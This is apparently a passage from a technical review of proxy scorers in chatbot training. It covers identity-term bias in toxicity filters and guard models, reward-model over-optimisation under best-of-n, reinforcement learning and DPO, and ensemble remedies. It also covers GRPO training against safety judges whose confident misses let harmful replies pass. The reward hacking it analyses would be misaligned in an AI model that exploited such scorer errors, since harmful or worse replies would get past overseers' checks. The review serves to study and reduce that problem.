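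The same arithmetic applies to a single score. Welbl and colleagues treat a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw set the scale using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. Suppose that in such a mixture, three of every four texts scoring 0.75 are toxic. If only 10% of texts are toxic, non-toxic texts are nine times as common as toxic ones, so the odds that a text with that score is toxic fall from 3:1 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If 1% of texts are toxic, the probability is about 3%.

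Base rates can't be the whole explanation. With both filters, only about 1% of non-toxic prompts produced any score above 0.5 in 25 attempts, so Perspective flagged at most about 1% of those continuations. That would be impossible if it still wrongly flagged 5% of harmless text. The filters must also have removed many harmless texts that looked toxic.

The filters seem to have reduced correct flags by a larger proportion than false alarms, which would make the remaining flags less reliable than before. This is expected for the BERT filter, because when a text passes BERT but still gets a high score from Perspective, the two classifiers disagree and at least one of them is wrong.

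Checking a coercion scorer against human ratings of ordinary replies doesn't establish its accuracy on replies selected for low coercion scores. The developer needs new human ratings of the optimised system's replies.

### What the filtered models lost

Many of the false alarms involved words for minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5. With the strict training filter, the share rose to 30.2%. For "Muslim", it rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filter had evidently reduced other kinds of flagged text much more. But when one of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations, 34% seemed toxic, 32% harmless, and the rest unclear.

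Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trace the bias to the labelled comments. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. Annotators who don't know African-American English also mistake harmless comments in it for toxic ones. Perspective gave 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English.

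A filter passes these errors on to the language model by removing harmless text along with toxic text. Welbl and colleagues measured the effect by the model's loss, its average cross-entropy error in predicting each next token. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Training on filtered data raised both losses, but more for text about women. The loss also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English.

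The extreme threshold probably causes some of this harm. Welbl and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 is advisable for moderating comments, but their strictest filter used 0.05. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied several filters to web text that mentioned well-known people. Perspective removed only 0.11% of the mentions of Western men and 0.13% of the mentions of Western women. Another classifier, built with a simple and fast method called fastText, removed 0.3% and 0.9%. The size of the bias therefore depends on the classifier as well as the threshold.

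Xu and colleagues found similar damage without retraining on filtered text. They tested four methods on GPT-2 medium, an even older model, and measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method has adjustable strength. At zero strength, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

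Crowdworkers also found that all four methods, including one that returned the least toxic of ten samples, made the model stray from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English. A supportive chatbot could similarly start to avoid some subjects. A useful reply to someone with a controlling partner may need words such as "threat", "guilt" and "afraid". If a coercion scorer has learned to associate those words with coercion, a reranker that uses it will tend to prefer replies that avoid the subject.

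Loss is a poor way to detect such avoidance when the filter works on finished text. Suppose a filter accepts 1 in 100 texts about women and all other texts. Texts about women then become at most 100 times less probable. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so for a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 0.046. In general, the rise is at most −ln(ε)/*n*, where ε is the lowest rate at which the filter accepts any text and *n* is the number of tokens.

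A filter could thus remove nearly all text about women while barely changing the loss. When Welbl and colleagues selected the best of several samples, the loss rose by a similar amount for every group (0.09 to 0.13), and they rightly decline to treat this as evidence of fairness. Counting how often each subject appears in the accepted text would be a more direct test.

### Do newer classifiers have the same bias?

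Audits published since 2025 suggest that newer classifiers still have some of this bias, but most of the audits can't separate it from real differences between the texts. The cleanest test changes one word and keeps the rest of the sentence the same. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran this test on five commercial moderation services in 2024, replacing words for majority groups with words for minorities (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025). The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

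Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, found nearly the opposite. Disparities were largest in OpenAI's service, especially for sexual orientation, and smallest in Google's. But they compared how often each service flagged different comments about different groups, and those comments may have differed in more than the group they mentioned. A classifier that flags at random also does well on this measure. So does one that flags most comments about every group, which may have helped Google's service, since it flagged 58.4% of harmless comments in one collection in Hartmann and colleagues' audit.

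*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer guard models on sentences from the web. All three were more likely to flag sentences that mentioned transgender people or women than to flag the comparison sentences.

| Guard model | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
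| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

These rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged. One of those filters is a list of sexual words, which matched 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. The guard models may therefore have reacted to sexual content, which was more common in the sentences about transgender people. The pattern also doesn't hold for every minority, since Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge flagged sentences about non-binary people slightly less often than sentences about men.

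Two linguistics students then rated 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. This isn't the error rate in normal use, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove a sentence from training data, not whether a chatbot should write it. The students' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was only 0.46. Changing one word at a time, as in the audit of commercial services, would show more clearly whether the guard models react to the group or to the rest of the sentence.

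Reward models, which score replies during training, can also pass on a bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Their accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American Language, and they often gave the version in that dialect the lower score. A filter with this bias would block some harmless replies, and training a chatbot to score well on such a reward model could teach it to avoid the dialect altogether.

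## Small reward models tested against a known standard

To find out how far a developer can optimise against a scorer before replies get worse, researchers need to judge the replies independently at many levels of optimisation. Collecting enough human ratings to do this is expensive. Welbl and colleagues collected thousands, which were only enough to compare a handful of filters.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" model. The researchers used the gold model to label which of two replies was better, trained a smaller proxy on thousands of these labels, and optimised a chatbot against the proxy. They then scored the chatbot's replies with the gold model. In this artificial setting the gold score is correct by definition, so researchers can measure the proxy's errors as often as they like.

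### How the gold score rises and falls

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion, a range that includes DistilRoBERTa's 82 million. All were reward models for general preference. The chatbot had 1.2 billion parameters and answered a broad mix of written instructions. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of the chatbot's replies and kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing.

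As they optimised the chatbot, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two simple formulas fit the gold score well. They use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original chatbots, and count the original chatbot's score as zero:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

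One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten candidate replies, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. Given 100, the proxy picked a reply about tornadoes, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34.

Random error alone can't explain such a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both vary according to the bell-shaped normal distribution. The expected gold gain is then a fixed share of the proxy gain:

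Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real. More selection is then inefficient, but it never makes the replies worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

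Wahi cites theoretical work in which the true score can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and later recover, depending on where the proxy's errors lie.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, so the benefit came almost entirely from a smaller β. With a larger proxy, the gold score therefore rose at about the same rate early on but kept rising for longer.

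More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the same examples made almost no difference. Guessing gives an error of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

The threshold doesn't apply directly to Manir and Oates's scorers, which were trained on ratings of 1,400 dialogues on a much narrower subject. But the result for repeated examples is a reason to be cautious about templates, because near-copies made from the same template may add almost as little information as exact repeats.

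Gao and colleagues also tested a chatbot with 6 billion parameters. It started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about as large. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers note that neither chatbot was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

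### How far best-of-n moves a system

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all the replies a chatbot could write from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). An ordinary reply is equally likely to have any rank. The best of *n* has rank *u* with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection makes that reply more probable. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected replies, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln *u*. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

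Best-of-n sampling with five candidates moves a system 0.81 nats from its starting point, and 56 candidates move it about 3.0. Once *n* is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats, so moving a system far this way takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues' largest test used 60,000 candidates and moved the system 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies, each with a probability of 50%. Choosing the best of several candidates can at most double the better reply's probability, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of candidates increases. With five candidates, the true divergence is 0.55 nats. The formula is accurate when each reply is so improbable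 that the candidates almost never repeat, as is common for long replies at ordinary temperatures.

It also assumes that all candidates come from the same chatbot with the same settings. Manir and Oates used different settings for each of their five candidates, so 0.81 nats is only a rough guide to how strongly their system selects. Their system could instead be compared with a chatbot that picks one of the five settings at random and writes a single reply. Reranking can then make a reply at most five times as probable, which limits the divergence to ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The system would reach this limit if one setting always won and the other settings never produced the same replies. The five settings surely overlap, so the real figure is probably well below 1.61.

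The divergence from the baseline chatbot is infinite, because the baseline's top-p setting gives some words a probability of exactly zero and other candidates can contain those words. A developer who wants to report a meaningful distance should sample all candidates with one setting, or at least state what the distance is measured from.

KL divergence, measured in nats, is also unsuitable for comparing optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement or the same amount of over-optimisation. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

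### How many labels a given amount of optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They reported that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log *M* or *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence.

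Their mathematical model is simple. Every possible reply has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each reply suits a given prompt with probability *p*. The comparisons are chosen before anyone knows the prompt or the rewards. The average gain over the original chatbot is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two parts. The part about divergence starts from a chatbot that ignores the rewards, so the reward of its reply follows the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how much an average can rise when a distribution moves by *K* nats. For any positive number *t*, it gives

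gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the part about labels, *M* comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The data contain no information about replies that were not compared, so choosing one yields no expected gain. The best choice is therefore the best of the compared replies that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of *m* draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 ln m), and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives the bound σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

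If *p* is 0.01, then with 1,000 comparisons ln(1 + 2pM) is ln 21, or 3.04, and the ceiling is 2.47σ. With 100,000 comparisons, it is ln 2,001, or 7.60, and the ceiling is 3.90σ. Making 100 times as many comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by 58%.

The higher ceiling helps only if the system is allowed to diverge far enough from its original behaviour. Best-of-n needs about 56 candidates to make full use of what 1,000 comparisons permit, and about 5,400 for 100,000 comparisons. With five candidates, the ceiling is 1.27σ in both cases, because the divergence of 0.81 nats is the smaller limit. Even a perfect scorer would gain only 1.16σ from five candidates. More labels could still bring a weak scorer closer to that figure, but large gains are unlikely with so few replies to choose from.

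Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and let each choose among up to 8,192 replies to 128 new prompts. They recorded each proxy's highest average gold score at any number of candidates. The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks each formula explained for the smallest proxy when all labels were correct.

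| Assumed growth | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weak evidence for the exact formula, because log M fits almost as well. The square-root version fit significantly better with larger proxies and correct labels, while log M fit slightly better with the smallest proxy and noisy labels. The fits also include a free constant, so they test the shape of the growth and don't confirm a figure such as 58%.

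Aouad and colleagues increased the data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest training set covered just two prompts. Part of the benefit of more data must therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same few topics may gain less.

The formula also doesn't explain why the gold score eventually falls. In the proof that the ceiling is nearly reachable, the proxy scores each reply by its expected true reward given the data. Raising this proxy's score also raises the true reward on average, so further optimisation can't lower the average true reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies that estimate true reward from their data less accurately than this ideal one.

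### Limits on divergence

The most common remedy in reinforcement learning is a penalty on KL divergence from the original chatbot. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. At any KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a weak penalty can be dangerous. It can turn a modest scoring error into a very common behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal optimised chatbot multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the proxy overrates a reply by one point, that reply becomes e^(1/λ) times too likely relative to correctly scored replies, which is 2.7 times when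 λ is 1 and 55 times when λ is 0.25.

They also calculated the highest reward that any method could reach at a given divergence. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to this limit, while DPO and two kinds of reinforcement learning stayed well below it. But they graded replies by the same reward the methods were optimising. So although best-of-n has an advantage when the scorer is right, it may also be the most efficient way to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

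A limit on divergence therefore helps only if it is chosen well. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting *K* grow with log(pM), but *p* is a simplification that nobody has measured for a real chatbot. A developer still needs an independent check to find out when the replies stop improving.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to train several proxies and distrust replies on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five proxies: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

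Suppose five proxies score one reply 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another reply 2.5. The first reply ranks higher by the mean, 3 to 2.5, because of the single score of 7. The second ranks higher by the lowest score, 2.5 to 2, and by the mean minus half the variance, 2.5 to 1.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Coste and colleagues also ran versions with a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 candidates, but taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. Ensembles of the 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, relative to the average single proxy.

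Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the chatbot improved much less.

These results are encouraging for small scorers, which take little enough compute to train five times. But Coste and colleagues' proxies differed only in the random choices during fine-tuning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined whether this variation is enough in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of an encoder-decoder model from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each version five times. Unlike Gao and Coste's teams, they used human preference data for two of their three tasks.

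The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when the researchers used them to select replies, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, partly because they made some of the same mistakes. In a summarisation test with the largest models, the selected summaries beat the original chatbot's in 85.3% of cases with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members had the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

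Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the replies were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show mathematically that, as an ensemble grows, the chatbot optimised against its mean approaches the one that would result from optimising against the proxies' expected score. Independent errors cancel out, but a shared error remains however many proxies a developer adds.

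Five coercion scorers trained on the same templates would probably have this problem, so a better ensemble would use encoders with different pretraining and dialogues from different sources. An ensemble may not need as much compute as several full models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers led to gold scores similar to those from three separate models.

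### Later tests

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) found the same gap between proxy and gold scores when it compared three reward models that chose among up to 405 replies. The standard model scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but a 7-billion-parameter gold model gave the standard model's choices the lowest scores.

Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh labels as the chatbot changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k. Going from one round to two therefore raises the score as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that each further round helps less.

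### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model during training. They used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. In place of the gold model, GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person.

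As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak constraint on divergence, they often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. Manir and Oates's chatbot, with 1.5 billion parameters, is closer in size to that model than to the others.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*. The similar curves therefore don't show that the same mechanism produced them.

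Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the training pairs, which don't fully determine how likely each reply should be. DPO's error depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies in each pair change relative to each other. Suppose there are three possible replies, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The error is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely. That is true if the chatbot gives A and B 50% each, but also if it gives almost all its probability to C, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest equally between A and B.

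For DPO, two training statistics, the error and the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly, had little relation to the quality of its summaries, so they gave little warning of the decline. A penalty for length didn't remove the decline. It is therefore worth saving several versions of the chatbot during training and having an independent grader compare them, especially when small scorers supply the labels, as in Manir and Oates's system.

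### A gold model is not a person

The gold-model design measures how well a proxy imitates another model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. For example, when the proxy chose from 30,000 candidate replies to the question about holes and water, it picked one about potholes. The gold model rated that reply 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so this counts as an improvement in the experiment.

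Gold and proxy models may also make the same errors, since both learn from similar text. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they graded outputs with a larger model trained on the same preference data as their proxies. They found more over-optimisation when they used a separate model that had not seen those data. Gold-model experiments may therefore understate the problem.

General preference is also a different property from coercion or dependency. In *Who's in Charge?*, using a general preference model to choose among up to 32 replies left the share of disempowering replies roughly unchanged. A chatbot's scores from a gold model of the same kind could improve steadily while the chatbot became no better at leaving decisions to the user.

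Coercion probably has a different distribution too. In Aouad and colleagues' model, there is always a slightly better reply to find, but many real replies contain no coercion at all. Once a system has found one of these, further selection can't reduce coercion, but it can still pick a reply that the scorer has misjudged. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are coercive, and the scorer is perfect except that it gives the best possible score to one coercive reply in every 1,000 replies. Any such reply will be selected whenever it is among the candidates.

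| Candidates | Coercive replies returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 39% |

Using the scorer to select from five candidates nearly eliminates coercion here, but selecting from 500 makes it almost four times as common as with no selection. The scorer is 99.9% accurate on ordinary replies throughout.

A developer could measure this curve for a real coercion scorer without training anything. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes the usual shortcut. The researchers write 256 replies to each prompt and score all of them with both the proxy and the gold model. If the proxy ranks a reply *i*-th from the bottom among *N*, the probability that it wins among *n* randomly drawn candidates is

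C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected result for every *n* up to 256 from a single set of replies. For coercion, a large LLM judge with a narrow question could serve as the gold model. People would then need to rate only the replies selected at a few points on the curve, such as 1, 5 and 50 candidates, to check whether the judge's curve matches their own.

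## Safety judges as rewards in reinforcement learning

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two chatbots against an automatic safety judge, and tracked the harmful replies that the judge confidently rated as safe. When the reward was the judge's probability, these replies became rarer in all 11 training runs, though in most runs they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful replies. When the reward was the same probability rounded to 0 or 1, they became more common.

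### The judges and the chatbots

The main judge is Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. A developer sends it a passage and a statement about the passage, and it returns only a probability that the statement is true (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*).

TypeSafe AI has not published Jev's size. The founder's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), gives only its price and speed. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers on such models, quotes the company's description of Jev as "neither small nor an LLM". Rašić (2026) points out in *Analyzing Jev, a new AI model* that even a model 100 times as large as the encoder ModernBERT would have only about 40 billion parameters. Jev may therefore be much larger than the scorers in Manir and Oates's system, but it costs about as little to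 run. Using Jev to judge the 76,800 replies in one training run cost $1.60 to $2.20, or $21 to $29 per million replies, close to the $25 that Jeon and colleagues' smaller encoder would cost.

The other judge, WildGuard, is an open guard classifier with 7 billion parameters. Smaller scorers would probably be less reliable as rewards, since Gao and colleagues found more over-optimisation with smaller proxy reward models.

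The chatbots were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Harmful requests made up 40% of the training prompts, and the rest were borderline or ordinary. For a harmful request, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the reply contained harmful content. For the other prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the reply was a refusal, which discouraged the chatbot from refusing everything.

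### How GRPO learns from scores

Lee and colleagues trained the chatbot with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The chatbot writes a group of eight replies to each prompt, and the judge scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes replies that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. A cap on the size of each change and a KL penalty keep the chatbot from changing too fast or too much. Each run had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step.

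Only score differences within a group matter. If seven replies score 1 and the eighth scores 0, the seven get about +0.4 each and the eighth gets about −2.6. If all eight score the same, they all get zero and the chatbot learns nothing from that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Seven scores of 0.99 and one of 0.98 again give +0.4 and −2.6, so training discourages a reply that the judge rates 2% likely to be harmful as strongly as one it rates certain to be harmful. This helps if small differences in score reflect real differences in safety, but it makes small errors count as much as large ones.

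### Four stages of validation

Cheap judges often work with a confidence gate. The judge's confidence is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger, where *p* is its probability of harm. If the confidence is below a threshold, a stronger "delegate" judge decides. Otherwise the cheap judge's verdict stands, so a confident miss never reaches the delegate. Lee and colleagues propose checking such a judge in four stages:

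1. **Before training**, the developer fixes the question and the threshold. The threshold is the lowest at which the judge's confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled replies.
2. **Offline checks** compare the judge with human labels on a larger set of existing replies, to find out which kinds of error it makes and whether other judges make the same ones.
3. **A trial under training** uses the judge as the reward while two reference judges, which never affect the reward, grade the chatbot's replies. The judge passes if the amount of confidently passed harm falls significantly. It fails if that amount rises significantly, and an unclear result goes to the last stage.
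4. **A human audit** samples replies from the end of training, including many that the judge passed with confidence.

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) reports that such judges can respond more to an answer's name than to its definition, so the question needs careful wording. According to Tang and Zheng, the names "yes" and "no" flipped 76.9% of decisions in one small open model and 19.5% in another. Lee and colleagues therefore defined "true" as "contains harmful content" and "false" as the opposite, so that each name matched its definition.

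The first stage gave a threshold of 0.93 for Jev and 0.99 for WildGuard. A hundred labelled replies is a small sample for setting these thresholds. Jev's confident verdicts were 95.9% accurate, so at most four were wrong, and changing one or two labels could have moved the threshold substantially.

Manir and Oates could not apply the protocol without changing their scorers. Each scorer returns a rating from 1 to 5 without a probability, so a gate has no confidence value to use. A scorer that returned a probability for each rating would solve this.

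### Misses before training

In WildGuardTest, a public collection with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies, or 11.2%. It confidently flagged none of the roughly 1,340 harmless ones. Its confident verdicts were about 97.7% accurate overall, because most replies were harmless and easy to pass. A judge can therefore meet a 95% accuracy requirement while confidently passing one harmful reply in nine.

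False alarms would push the chatbot away from some good replies, but confident misses are a particular concern for a reward because they give nearly full reward to some bad ones. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced confident misses to 1.9% of harmful replies, but the delegate would then have had to judge 63% of all replies instead of 19.4%.

Other judges miss many of the same replies. Lee and colleagues set the gates of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard so that each also delegated 19.4% of replies. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 harmful replies, including 15 of the 30 that Jev confidently missed. WildGuard confidently missed 33, including 16 of Jev's 30. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would have missed only three or four of those 30. A developer who used WildGuard to recheck Jev's confident passes would therefore catch about half of the harmful replies among them, rather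 than the almost nine-tenths expected with independent errors. Some of the overlap may come from replies that the human labellers wrongly marked as harmful, since any accurate judge would pass those.

### The share and the amount of passed harm

Lee and colleagues used two measures of confidently passed harm during training. The gate-pass rate is the percentage of harmful replies that the judge confidently passes. The passed-harm rate is the percentage of all replies to harmful requests that are both harmful and confidently passed. The two rates can move in opposite directions, as they did in the first of the two main Llama runs with each reward. The table gives counts per 10,000 replies to harmful requests, based on Qwen3Guard's labels of which replies are harmful.

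| Reward | Period | Harmful replies | Confidently passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | First 50 steps | 1,030 | 148 | 14% |
| | Steps 150–299 | 300 | 54 | 18% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | First 50 steps | 1,710 | 241 | 14% |
| | Steps 150–299 | 1,650 | 393 | 24% |
| WildGuard's probability | First 50 steps | 880 | 27 | 3% |
| | Steps 150–299 | 40 | 21 | 55% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, the harm that Jev passed fell by 64% and the remaining harm by 72%. The share of harm that Jev passed rose only because the harm it could detect fell faster. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration". They reserve "escape" for a rise in the amount of passed harm, which happened with the 0-or-1 reward.

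The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, significantly in seven, while the share rose in nine. The amount also fell in 10 of the 11 when measured by the second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. These runs covered both chatbots, two versions of Jev and several strengths of optimisation, so the finding doesn't depend on a single setting.

The comparison has a weak baseline because the "before" figure is an average over the first 50 steps, when the chatbot is already learning. Runs with the same seed used the same prompts in the same order, yet the harmful share of their early replies ranged from 7.7% to 17.1% on Llama, so much had evidently changed within those steps. A rise in passed harm at the very beginning would be hard to see. The chatbot's replies to the same prompts before training would have been a better baseline.

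### Why 0-or-1 rewards teach little

The 0-or-1 reward gives a reward of 1 to any reply that Jev rates as less than 50% likely to be harmful. In many groups, all the replies therefore get the same reward, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. Suppose 1% of replies fail, spread evenly over the prompts. The probability that all eight replies in a group pass is 0.99⁸, so about 92% of groups provide no training signal. Groups in which all eight replies fail also provide none, although the chatbot most needs correction on those prompts.

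In the experiment, all responses received the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful requests under the 0-or-1 scheme on Llama, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. That is still high, probably because Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, as Tang and Zheng report, so eight plain refusals could easily all receive 0.01.

Lee and colleagues add that 0-or-1 rewards give the remaining groups an oversized signal, because the scores in those groups vary by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.06 for probability scores. This explanation is doubtful, since their version of GRPO divides by this same variation, so a larger variation doesn't by itself produce a larger update.

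A likelier reason for the rise in harmful replies that the judge passes is that the 0-or-1 reward creates ties. Suppose the judge gives a plain refusal a 1% probability of harm and a harmful reply in the same group 5%. The probability reward gives them 0.99 and 0.95, and even this small gap makes GRPO clearly favour the refusal. The 0-or-1 reward gives both a 1, so training doesn't favour the refusal over the harmful reply. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

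Passed harm rose significantly in both 0-or-1 runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The trained chatbots still gave harmful answers to fewer of HarmBench's requests than the original did, so a benchmark would not have revealed the problem. When gpt-4o-mini replaced Jev and gave a yes-or-no verdict, passed harm also rose in both Llama runs, though not significantly, and fell slightly in both Qwen runs. Lee and colleagues did not try the 0-or-1 version of Jev's score on Qwen, so the evidence against that version consists of two runs on one chatbot.

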